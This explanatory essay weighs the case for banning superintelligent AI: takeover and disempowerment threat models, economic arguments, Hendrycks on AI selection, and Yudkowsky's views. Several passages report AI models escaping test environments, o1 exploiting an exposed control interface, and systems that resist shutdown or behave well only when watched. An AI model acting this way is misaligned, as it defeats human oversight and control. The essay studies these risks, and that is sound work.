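# Should superintelligent systems be barred from existing because they might outcompete humans?

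## What is the argument for barring systems that could outcompete us?

Superintelligence usually means an AI system much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say they aim to build one, and since 2025 a broad group of scientists, politicians and campaigners has asked governments to forbid it. The writer most associated with that demand, the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, believes that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The case for a ban also rests on an older and more general idea, that people should not create beings able to outcompete them for things they need. Critics answer that this idea is mistaken, or that no ban could work.

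The argument for a ban depends partly on how superintelligence is defined. Some definitions are based on ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Similarly, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 petition with 71,390 signatures, refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, uses a definition based on effects. His September 2026 article, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, defines superintelligence as "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems powerful enough to outcompete humanity" which no human can control. This definition would exclude an obedient machine that excelled at everything,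 and it makes "superintelligence could outcompete us" true by definition. A definition based on ability is better for testing the case for a ban because it leaves that claim open to argument.

### Three things "outcompete" can mean

To outcompete others is to beat them in a contest for something both sides need or want, so that they lose it. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't outcompete anyone in this sense, because people still play chess. If superintelligent systems outcompeted people, people might lose their work, the resources and power they need to live, or their place as the ones who decide the future.

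*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes all of these losses, beginning with work, without assuming that any machine plots against anyone. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending at around 70%. Firms serve human wants because humans have money, and most humans have money because they can do useful work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to more complex ones. If a system can do the complex tasks too, people have no other work to move to, and income no longer goes mainly to workers. People might still live well on dividends or state payments.

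A graver risk is that people lose access to resources. AI systems might use land, energy and raw materials more efficiently than people, driving up prices until people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks rich. Kulveit and colleagues call this absolute disempowerment. AI systems could also take resources by force, as Miotti expects, if they could overpower governments and their security services.

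People could also keep their wealth and lose their authority. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls the economic side of this relative disempowerment, in which humans stay prosperous while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes one way this could happen. Companies replace managers with AI because refusing would put them at a disadvantage, armed forces come to rely on automated defences that they cannot safely remove, and control passes to AI through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". In a 2026 post reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." The completed change, in which AI systems replace humans as the leading form of intelligent life, whether by force or by consent, is called succession.

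Someone who fears only unemployment has a much weaker reason to want a ban than someone who fears starvation or subjection. Money can at least partly make up for lost wages, but it cannot restore people's say over the future once superintelligent systems control it.

### The argument in five premises

Advocates seldom lay out the whole case in one place. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Superintelligent systems can be built.
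2. They would be able to outcompete humans.
3. Humans would then probably lose something they are entitled to keep.
4. Creators may refuse to create what would do this to them, and may forbid one another to create it.
5. A ban can prevent the loss at an acceptable cost.

From these it follows that governments may, and arguably should, forbid the creation of superintelligent systems.

The step from the second premise to the third needs support, because being able to take something doesn't mean taking it. Parents could outcompete their small children for food but don't. Advocates usually fill the gap with the difficulty of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, including care for human interests. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out the standard reasoning, which comes largely from Bostrom and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.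 On this account, power is useful for so many different goals that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans, and the problem will grow until humanity has no power left. The argument doesn't require the systems to be malicious. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks down the version that Yudkowsky published with Nate Soares, in which a system's indifference to humans is likewise enough for them to die.

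Kulveit and colleagues argue for the third premise differently. In their account, people can lose control of the economy and the state even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks, because the owners are competing with one another. Solving alignment in the ordinary sense would answer the first argument but not this one.

Each premise assumes the earlier ones. If somebody gives each of the first three a probability of 70%, given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. That person thinks the loss less likely than not but might still support a ban, since a one-in-three chance of a very great loss can justify large sacrifices. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, asks what governments should do if the chance of human extinction is "only" 10%. A cautious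 advocate therefore doesn't need a claim as strong as the "probably" in the third premise. Weakening it makes the argument depend more on the fifth premise, because sacrifices that are acceptable for averting a near-certain disaster may be too great for averting an unlikely one.

One half of the fourth premise, that nobody has a duty to build a rival, is fairly easy to accept. The other half is harder to defend, because a ban also binds people who would like to build one. To justify that, the advocate must show that the danger falls on others who have not agreed to it.

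### Where the objections fall

Most of the public disagreement concerns the first three premises. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used a set of language models to extract chains of reasoning about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It then compared optimists and pessimists about existential risk in pairs, and counted the disagreements that did not merely follow from another disagreement. Of these, 40.1% were about causes and mechanisms, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about present facts and 11.1% about values. The optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about whether extinction would be bad. However, the comparison covered risk, not prohibition, so it may understate how much people disagree about what they may forbid.

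Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, disputes nearly every step of this argument in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a 2026 reply to Miotti published in Persuasion. Kaplan answers the first two premises by arguing that intelligence is a subjective judgment, like beauty, so comparing machines with people is pointless, and that self-improvement always levels off, just as a web browser can get faster only until pages load instantly. Neither objection is very strong. An automated rival can take all of a firm's customers whether or not anyone can place both on one scale of intelligence. And the fact that self-improvement has a limit is no evidence that the limit is near human ability.

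Kaplan's stronger objection, to the third premise, is that computers have no goals beyond their instructions and that a superintelligent one would wait for input. Kaplan's example is an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards and told the model to attempt advanced exploits. Once out, the model finished its task and reported the results. This counts against the idea of a machine that spontaneously develops its own ambitions, but it supports the power-seeking argument, in which a system pursues an assigned goal by means its makers did not intend.

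In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) argues that even a misaligned, acquisitive superintelligence would not destroy humanity. If several such systems compete and people can flee from one to another, each has a reason to treat them tolerably. A single system with a lasting stake in what humans produce would tax them rather than ruin them, as a prudent autocrat does. Even one with no long-term stake might trade, because people could withhold their future output. Humans fare worse in each case than in the one before. Thompson's results, if they hold, weaken the claim that people would lose the means to live. They don't address the loss of authority, because people ruled by a rational autocrat have already lost it.

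Objections to the fourth premise are moral. One of them appeals to the interests of the machines, some of which might be moral patients, beings whose interests count morally for their own sake. At a summit on advanced AI, David Wood encountered the argument that because people can already imagine sentient AIs, it might be unethical to prevent them from existing. Wood considers this a sleight of hand. Concern for machines can also be a reason not to build them. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) discusses a view it attributes to Bryson, that we should avoid building any system that could plausibly have moral status.

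The fifth premise draws practical objections. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes the most common one, which is that states adopt only what serves their own interest, and each does better by racing whatever the others do, even when all of them see that the race could end in catastrophe. The paper disputes this and argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. Much of the argument about enforcement concerns compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems. Writing in Persuasion in June 2026, Miotti argued that inspectors could track it, because a handful of firms make the advanced chips and satellites can see the data centres. Kaplan replies that a data centre could just as well be streaming films, and that no clear line separates superintelligence from the systems already on sale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial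 Superintelligence* also concedes that its treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose losses on industry and open some paths to authoritarian rule.

Critics who call a ban untenable may therefore mean either of two things. The justification objection is that the principle behind the ban is wrong or inconsistent. It challenges the claim that a ban is permissible, and the word "entitled" in the third premise. The feasibility objection is that states could not agree on a ban, enforce it or keep it, which challenges only the fifth premise. A person can accept one objection and reject the other. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of legal personality, finds that pre-emptive prohibition "offers moral clarity but practical difficulty". Kaplan's doubts about machine goals fit neither objection, because if they are sound, a ban would be unnecessary even if it were permissible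 and workable.

### A permanent bar, a conditional prohibition and a pause

The word "ban" covers several proposals. A permanent bar forbids anyone from ever creating a given kind of system. A conditional prohibition lasts until stated conditions are met. A pause stops work for a limited time and can end before the problem is solved.

Most current proposals would bar superintelligence only until certain conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute's petition asks for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. Other texts read more like a permanent bar. A treaty article reproduced in *Understanding as an Explicit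 and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* forbids each party to develop superintelligence "by any means", and the article itself names no condition for lifting the ban. Miotti's September article, which welcomes the bills then before the British and American legislatures, names none either. Miotti also rejects the "pacing" that some AI companies propose, arguing that reaching the same danger later does not remove it.

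Whether the argument supports a conditional or a permanent ban depends on which loss the ban is meant to prevent. If people would lose their lives or livelihoods because nobody can yet align such a system, the argument supports only a ban that lasts until somebody can. If humanity would lose its role as the one making the decisions, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence might take that role. Only this second worry leads towards a permanent ban, unless people may consent to give up the role, which is perhaps why the petition calls for public support as well as safety.

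### Butler's letter of 1863

The dispute predates the computer. On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*, treats machines as a new kingdom of life beside the plants and animals. He argues that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals, so watches may one day drive clocks to extinction. "We are ourselves creating our own successors," he writes. People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler predicts that this power will be to machines what intellect has been to humans.

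Butler expects machines to end human supremacy but not to massacre people or otherwise harm them. Man will become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and will probably be better off for it, because the machines will need people to feed them, mend them and build their young. Butler nevertheless demands a wider ban than any now before a parliament, declaring that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them", with no exceptions, and calling for a return to the primeval condition of the race. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, since in the same letter he identifies a rudimentary organ on a tobacco pipe and looks forward to the courtship of steam engines.

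Butler also anticipated the objection that a ban isn't feasible. If anyone says that destroying the machines is impossible, he answers that "this at once proves that the mischief is already done" and that human servitude has begun. Being unable to give up machines is a sign of dependence, so his reply supports the premise that people stand to lose something. But it doesn't support the premise that a ban can prevent the loss, and if Butler is right that servitude has begun, his call to destroy the machines comes too late. Today's campaigners have an easier case in one respect, because they want to forbid a machine that nobody depends on yet. They also see a need to act quickly. Miotti warned in June 2026 that better algorithms and smaller chips could, within a few years, make superintelligence cheap enough to build without inspectors noticing.

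## Would superintelligent systems in fact outcompete humans?

Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so the evidence comes from narrower contests that AI has begun to win. AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, the leading models struggled with arithmetic three years ago. In 2025 they were roughly level with the best high-school competitors. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026, and calls this unprecedented in the history of science.

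On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved at least 372 of about 4,000 long-standing maths problems it had set them. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), an average solution took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by the models the firm sells. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that 90 of the results were on one list of the top 500 open problems. The agents' success rate was about 9% on questions that had defeated specialists for decades, and they mostly worked from a single prompt. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had steered the company's model, Claude, towards the right approach, but he writes in the announcement that "Claude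 far outpaced me near the finish line" (reproduced in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Whether this means that AI has outcompeted mathematicians depends on what they were competing for. djbinder contrasts mathematics with Go, where professionals can keep playing one another however strong the machines become, because the game is a contest between people. A theorem needs proving only once, so a graduate student who has spent three years on a problem loses it for good when a machine solves it, even though everyone, including the student, gains the theorem.

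Younger mathematicians seem to see it as a loss. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Woodruff, 2026) contains answers from graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* reports that about 70% of the 268 participants said their odds of staying in the profession had fallen since mid-July, while 9% said they had risen. About 76% expected permanent posts to become harder to get, and 77% felt less motivated to do research. Most of them answered before the October release. The survey measured fears rather than job losses, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. Still, students may leave the field because of a gloomy forecast even if it turns out to be wrong.

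A professor with 45 years in mathematics is more hopeful, arguing in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026) that mathematicians came to value proofs more than understanding them, and that much of the work of understanding remains. The professor's example is compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI scanner build an image from far fewer measurements. Inventing it required asking the right question, which the professor doubts today's models would have known how to do. Even if that is true of today's models, a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and asking good questions is one of them. The professor's argument suggests that mathematicians will have work in the next few years, but it doesn't show that machines could never do that work.

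### How fast capability turns into displacement

AI research is the contest that matters most for superintelligence, because a system that does it well can help build its successor. In a reaction that Zvi quotes, Yudkowsky writes that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is short of weapons grade, though the same process might soon go further. His inference is uncertain because new training methods have to be tested in experiments, which can be slow and expensive, while a computer can check every step of a proof.

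Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept much of this but reach a calmer conclusion. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Their main claim is that how soon AI has its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast models improve.

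If a model could diagnose better than a hospital's doctors, it still wouldn't replace them on the day of its release. The hospital would have to rewrite its procedures, somebody would have to settle who is liable for a mistake, and patients would have to agree to it. Mathematics had almost none of these obstacles. An AI company could choose open problems, solve them and publish the answers by itself, without waiting for any university to buy software or retrain its staff. Where a machine's output is useful on its own in this way, the machine's capability determines how quickly it outcompetes people. Most paid work probably requires the kinds of changes the hospital would have to make.

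The friction also lasts only as long as people run the organisations adopting AI. A new firm staffed mainly by AI has no established practices to change, and if it undercuts its rivals, they must copy it or close. So Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give good grounds for expecting a slower transition than the mathematical results suggest, but superintelligent systems could still outcompete people by the end of it. The slower pace matters for the case for a ban because a government with twenty years to adjust has more options than one with two.

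### Comparative advantage and the horses

Economists have an older reason to think that people could live alongside a rival who beats them at everything. Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing every good. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* illustrates it with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, which each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. The figures are hours of work.

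| | 10 hot dogs | 15 buns | 30 of each, without trade | 30 of each, with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but it still gains from trade. It spends 8 extra hours making 30 more buns and swaps them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, which would have taken it 9 hours to make. Sylvania spends 15 hours making those hot dogs and saves the 20 hours it would have spent on the buns. Both gain because Freedonia gives up more buns to make a hot dog than Sylvania does. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Any exchange rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog, such as the rate of 2 in this example, therefore leaves both countries better off.

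With a superintelligence in Freedonia's place, people might always have something to sell, as the principle seems to imply, but they wouldn't necessarily earn enough to live on. The calculation assumes two countries that already exist, feed themselves and own their land, and it shows only that trade saves them some hours. Sylvania's alternative to trading is 50 hours of work. If the alternative were for Freedonia to take over Sylvania's fields and farm them itself, the table wouldn't show whether Freedonia would do that or trade.

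The LessWrong post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* revisits an example from David Ricardo, the economist who made comparative advantage famous. Without trade, England needs 220 hours to produce a unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs 170. Ricardo saw in 1817 that the example depends on labour and capital staying in their home countries. If they could move freely, he wrote, it would be advantageous to make both the wine and the cloth in Portugal. English workers in the example keep their customers partly because Portugal cannot add more Portuguese workers at will, whereas an AI company can add workers by renting more computers and running more copies of its AI.

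The cost of running such a system puts a ceiling on human pay. Suppose a copy costs $1 an hour to run and does in that hour what a person does in 100. No employer with access to it would then pay the person more than one cent an hour for the same work. The person would still have a comparative advantage in something, and both sides would gain from a deal at half a cent an hour, but nobody can live on that. In *We Won't Be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar result for an economy in which AI can do all human work. As The Algorithmic Bridge describes the paper, wages become tied to the cost of reproducing a person's labour with computing power, and labour's share of total income approaches zero. Even a tiny share could still be a decent income if computing power stayed scarce and valuable, or if total income grew fast enough. The ceiling depends on what an hour of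 machine work will cost, which nobody knows.

Horses are the usual example of what happens when work becomes worth less than the worker's upkeep. After tractors arrived, a horse's ploughing still had value, but often less than the cost of its hay, stable and pasture. Farmers therefore stopped keeping horses, and many were slaughtered, an outcome consistent with the laws of economics. Yudkowsky makes the same point about people when he says that European settlers sometimes gained more by taking Native Americans' land than by leaving them the land and trading with them.

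Unlike horses, many people own land, houses and shares, and nearly all adults in democracies can vote, so people whose labour was worthless could still live on rents, dividends and tax-funded payments. That answers the horse analogy as long as courts and governments can make the machines and their owners respect human property, and whether they can do so is a separate question from what happens to wages.

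### The sunlight calculation

Some people who want faster AI development, known as effective accelerationists, argue instead that the Solar System is so large that superintelligences will have no use for Earth and will leave it alone. Yudkowsky's essay is mainly a reply to this argument.

Suppose that a superintelligence wants energy and surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson shell. If people are to have daylight, it must leave a gap. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius of about 6.4 million metres at a distance of about 150 billion metres. The share of sunlight that it catches is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere with the larger radius:

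π(6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ 4π(1.5 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is about one part in 2.2 billion. In Yudkowsky's example, the same fraction of the French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's fortune of about $170 billion is $77. Arnault wouldn't miss the money, but he still wouldn't give it to a stranger who asked for it on those grounds.

The price may be higher than $77. Because Earth moves around the Sun, collectors on their own orbits would have to stay out of the whole band of sky it passes through. That band is about 1/23,000 of the sphere, or roughly $7 million for Arnault. If the collectors could turn aside as Earth passed, the price would fall back to nearly $77. Either amount is a very small part of the total.

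The calculation shows that size alone doesn't protect anyone. Leaving a gap in the shell would lose only a little energy, but a system that wants energy and has no interest in what lives on Earth has no reason to give up even that much. Offering it something in return has the problem described above. Yudkowsky compares the plan to getting $77 out of Arnault for a single biscuit. Arnault would have to want a biscuit and be unable to buy one for less elsewhere, and a superintelligence could probably get more from Earth's share of sunlight than people could make with it.

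The calculation assumes that the system doesn't care about people. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, saying that Arnault could easily spend $77 on a biscuit "if he wanted to" and that almost everything depends on those words. If a superintelligence cared about people even slightly, it would be excellent news that they need so little. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A system with even a faint wish to keep them alive could supply that many times over, though it might find a way to do so that uses fewer resources than leaving them their planet. The dispute over sunlight therefore depends on whether anybody can give a system that wish, an alignment question that the size of the Solar System hardly affects.

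The argument also assumes that at least one superintelligence will seek all the energy it can get, rather than stopping at a few gigawatts. In support, Yudkowsky points to a security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to break into some software and retrieve a hidden string of text, but a fault in the test stopped the software from starting. The model scanned the network and found a control interface that someone had left open on the machine hosting the test. It used the interface to launch a new copy of the software with an instruction to print the string. The model was persistent, but it was finishing the task it was set, so the test is weak evidence that a system would seek energy without limit.

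Yudkowsky's commercial argument is more convincing. If OpenAI built an AI that lived off one solar panel in the woods and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, a competitor would carry on. Companies are advertising systems that will cure cancer and ageing, and a system that gives up easily won't do either. A hundred contented superintelligences would protect humans from a discontented one only if they were willing and able to restrain it.

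### Thompson's reply: why a thief might leave something behind

Thompson grants the pessimists nearly all their assumptions. The superintelligence in his model gives human welfare no weight and wants, for example, zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, so the system must buy it or steal it, and stealing is cheaper.

Thompson begins with a system that governments can still punish. It trades honestly if the threat of punishment is credible, which requires that punishing a theft would leave people better off than tolerating it. He then removes the power to punish and considers three situations, each meant to be worse for people than the last.

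In the first, several equally strong superintelligences each control an area, and people can flee from one area to another with part of their capacity to produce zinc. The local system may steal everything. It may also "skim", taking less, so that people stay. Let *S* be what it gains in one period by stealing everything, *T* what it gains in each period by skimming, and *s* the poor takings left in later periods once people have fled. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it places today on a unit of gain one period from now, so that a patient system has a *δ* close to 1. Skimming pays if

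*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The right-hand side is what the system gives up today by holding back. The left-hand side is what it would lose later by driving people away. If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, the system skims whenever *δ* is at least 0.5. People then lose part of their output each period and get nothing in return, but they keep the rest.

This works only if the systems don't collude, people can leave, and the place they flee to robs them less than the place they left. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it needs less zinc, or because it is more benevolent. The second reason assumes some of the alignment that the model was meant to do without.

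The second situation is a monopoly, in which one system rules everywhere and people have no choices left to make. Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a bandit who settles down and expects to rob the same villages every year will leave the villagers enough to make farming worthwhile. Such a superintelligence has what Olson called an encompassing interest in its victims' prosperity. It taxes them if the same inequality holds with the tax in place of the skimming, and otherwise takes everything at once. Thompson expects it to be patient, since a digital system can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. Because patience favours taxing people over taking everything, he warns that building AI systems with short-sighted preferences, which some safety researchers favour, could backfire. A patient ruler might also bind itself to a fixed tax rate so that people would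 invest more.

People would survive under such a ruler, but the ruler would set their standard of living. Thompson acknowledges that the logic also fits slavery. The system would provide food, health care and schooling to the extent that these raised output, and would avoid torture to the extent that it lowered output.

In the third situation, the system has only one chance to take what people produce, perhaps because many rivals have insecure claims on the same people, so the prospect of next year's harvest doesn't restrain it. People can still protect themselves by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. A system that wants more zinc must then pay for it in advance. It will do so if *β*, the value it places on a gain that arrives after the short delay, is at least *I*/*E*, where *E* is the worth of the trade and *I* is what it can get by ignoring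 people and looking elsewhere. If *E* is 5 and *I* is 4, *β* must be at least 0.8. A less patient system leaves people alone at bare subsistence.

Thompson says that people fare worse on credit than under the monopolist. The model's payoffs don't obviously support this, because people whom the system pays in advance receive the full gains from trade, while those under the monopolist pay tax forever. He may be thinking of the impatient system, or of the poverty people must accept to make the threat believable. He concludes that complete predation occurs only if people can't punish the system, can't leave, and face a system too impatient to wait.

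All of these results depend on people still having something worth taking after they have been robbed once. Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote with comparative advantage. He says that a superintelligence may be better than people at making zinc, but will leave the zinc to them because its thinking time is worth more in interstellar engineering. The horse problem applies here too, because the system needn't spend its attention on zinc if it can build simple machines to mine it, using the land and energy that people now use.

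The model gives the system no such option, and adding one changes the result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system can pay a one-time cost of 20 to replace people with machines, which bring in 7 per period from the next period on, compared with 6 from taxing people. If *δ* is 0.9, taxing people forever is worth 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 today and replacing them is worth (0.9 × 7) ÷ 0.1 − 20 = 43, so the system keeps them. If *δ* is 0.99, taxing is worth 600 and replacing is worth 673, so the system replaces them. Patience protected people in Thompson's version, but here it endangers them, because a more patient system will pay a large cost now for a slightly higher income later. People would be safe at any level of patience if they produced more than the machines that could replace them, but whether they would is in dispute.

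Thompson considers a system that needs nothing from people and harms them only by accident, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, but that would work only if they had something it wanted and couldn't simply take.

His argument therefore gives people much more reassurance about the early years, when machines still depend on human-run mines, power stations and repair crews, than about later ones. Even a hostile system would have reason to keep its suppliers alive while it depended on them.

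### Natural selection among AI systems

In Thompson's model, competition among AI systems is good for people, but Dan Hendrycks, director of the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, thinks it is the main danger. His paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's observation that natural selection can happen without genes, as long as the members of a population vary, traits pass from one generation to the next, and some traits help their bearers to spread. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers build many different models, new models inherit the designs and data of older ones, and the models that customers and armies prefer multiply while the rest disappear.

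Hendrycks then argues that systems that take over human jobs, gather resources, resist being switched off or deceive when it helps them will tend to crowd out systems that hold back. He calls such traits selfish, meaning only that they help a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not it has selfish feelings. Companies and armies have an incentive to let AIs act without waiting for human approval, because they can then move faster than rivals that wait. No developer needs to want the outcome, since each may just be trying to stay in business. The process could also run far faster than it does in animals, because generations of software can follow one another within months or even days.

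Animals also evolved to cooperate, but Hendrycks argues that the reasons they do so would mostly leave people out. Animals help their relatives because they share genes, but AI systems would have more in common with one another than with us. Animals also return favours when the partner has something to offer, and people may have little to offer a superintelligence. Thompson describes systems that compete for people, as towns compete for taxpayers, whereas Hendrycks describes systems that compete with one another for customers and resources, where keeping people involved puts them at a disadvantage. Either could be right, depending on whether people produce more than they consume.

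In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich give the most developed criticism. They accept that AI development fits the minimal definition of natural selection, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders use foresight to choose which animals reproduce, and people have bred dogs and cattle for docility. Developers and buyers likewise select AI systems, and they mostly want software that is obedient and harmless, so even fierce market competition need not produce ruthless systems.

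This objection defeats any claim that selfish AI is inevitable, but it has two gaps. First, people choosing AI systems can select only for behavior they can observe, and they can't distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that does so only when watched. Second, a firm may sincerely prefer a docile system but still buy a more aggressive one if the docile one would lose it contracts. Hendrycks's argument therefore holds up best in settings such as war and finance, where buyers have rivals of their own.

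Another objection is that selection needs a population. If a single superintelligence came to dominate and copied itself exactly, selection would have little variation to act on. People would then avoid the evolutionary process that Hendrycks describes, but they would still face Thompson's monopolist.

Selection also favours different AI systems in different environments, and governments can change the environment. Fines, liability, licensing and bans all alter which systems make money. Hendrycks himself proposes changing the environment by carefully designing AI systems' motives, limiting what they may do and building institutions that reward cooperation. His argument is therefore a forecast about unrestrained competition.

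Boudry and Friederich agree with him on one case, in which AI systems go feral and reproduce by themselves without human supervision. Such systems could evolve much as wild animals do and become a grave danger, so the comparison with dogs holds only as long as people choose each new generation of AI systems.

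## What does Eliezer Yudkowsky hold, and how has his view changed?

Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, but he began his career trying to build one as fast as possible. In between, in 2008 and 2009, he wrote several essays about what kind of superintelligence people should want. His texts contain two different arguments, which support different rules. In one, superintelligences treat people kindly but still take the leading role from them. In the other, a superintelligence kills everyone because its makers couldn't control what it wanted. The common summary that he thinks nobody should create a being able to outcompete its creator conflates the 2008 and 2009 essays with his later warnings.

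### The case for hurrying

In *Sites* (1996), an email announcing the essay *Staring into the Singularity*, the 17-year-old Yudkowsky offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He used "Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He thought it was pointless to discuss life afterwards, because people couldn't comprehend such beings.

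The essay opened with a calculation, which the blogger Laurel Papworth (2005) reproduced in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that AI systems as capable as people take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of research takes them one calendar year, the next takes six months, and so on:

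2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Speed would therefore grow without limit within four years of machines matching people. Yudkowsky put the date at 2021 and added, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner." The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that research speeds up exactly as much as the researchers' thinking, with no delay while factories make the new chips.

His reason for hurrying was moral. In 1997 he thought he could prove that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do, and he reconstructed the proof in a 2008 essay, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Either life has a meaning or it has none. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero. Let *p* be the probability of that, and let *V* be what an action is worth if life does have a meaning. The action's expected value is then

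*p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × *V*

The first term is the same for every action, so anyone choosing between actions can ignore it and act as if life has a meaning. The young Yudkowsky argued that since people had debated that meaning for some 2,500 years without discovering it, they should build a machine clever enough to find out. If anyone objected that the machine would wipe out humanity, he answered that either wiping out humanity was right, or nothing was right or wrong, in which case building the machine wasn't wrong either.

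Yudkowsky later wrote that he couldn't count the flaws in his earlier argument. The most important was an assumption he hadn't noticed, that any reasoning able to compel every possible mind to act would match what people mean by "right". Without that assumption, a machine can be far cleverer than people and have no interest in doing what they would call good.

By September 1998 he was less sure that people would survive. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), another email, he still felt certain that the "Powers", his name for superintelligences, would be ethical, but he thought they might take people apart for their atoms if efficiency required it. He endorsed this succession without asking whether the rest of humanity would agree. "Is it so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater", he asked, noting that all earlier generations had died and that humanity would certainly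 be gone in a billion years.

*The Plan to Singularity* (1999) proposed building a "seed AI" by 2010, and preferably by 2005. This program would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself until it was more intelligent. Yudkowsky set the deadline because he feared a war fought with nanotechnology, which he thought could sterilise the Earth. He defined failure as the destruction of all intelligent life in the Solar System, and said that billions of deaths would probably count as a partial failure. He thought a complete and enforceable ban on AI research was unlikely in the United States, but wrote that supporters should resist regulation, or evade it if it passed, and might have to move the work to Australia or China. Campaigners who now insist that a ban must be worldwide are trying to prevent that kind of move.

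### Why he stopped

The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opened in July 2000 to carry out such plans. Yudkowsky soon began to work on "Friendly AI", his term for a system designed to care about people, but at first he kept the old plan and added this to it. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he says he was fighting a rearguard action in this period, admitting a growing chance that he had been wrong but never saying so outright.

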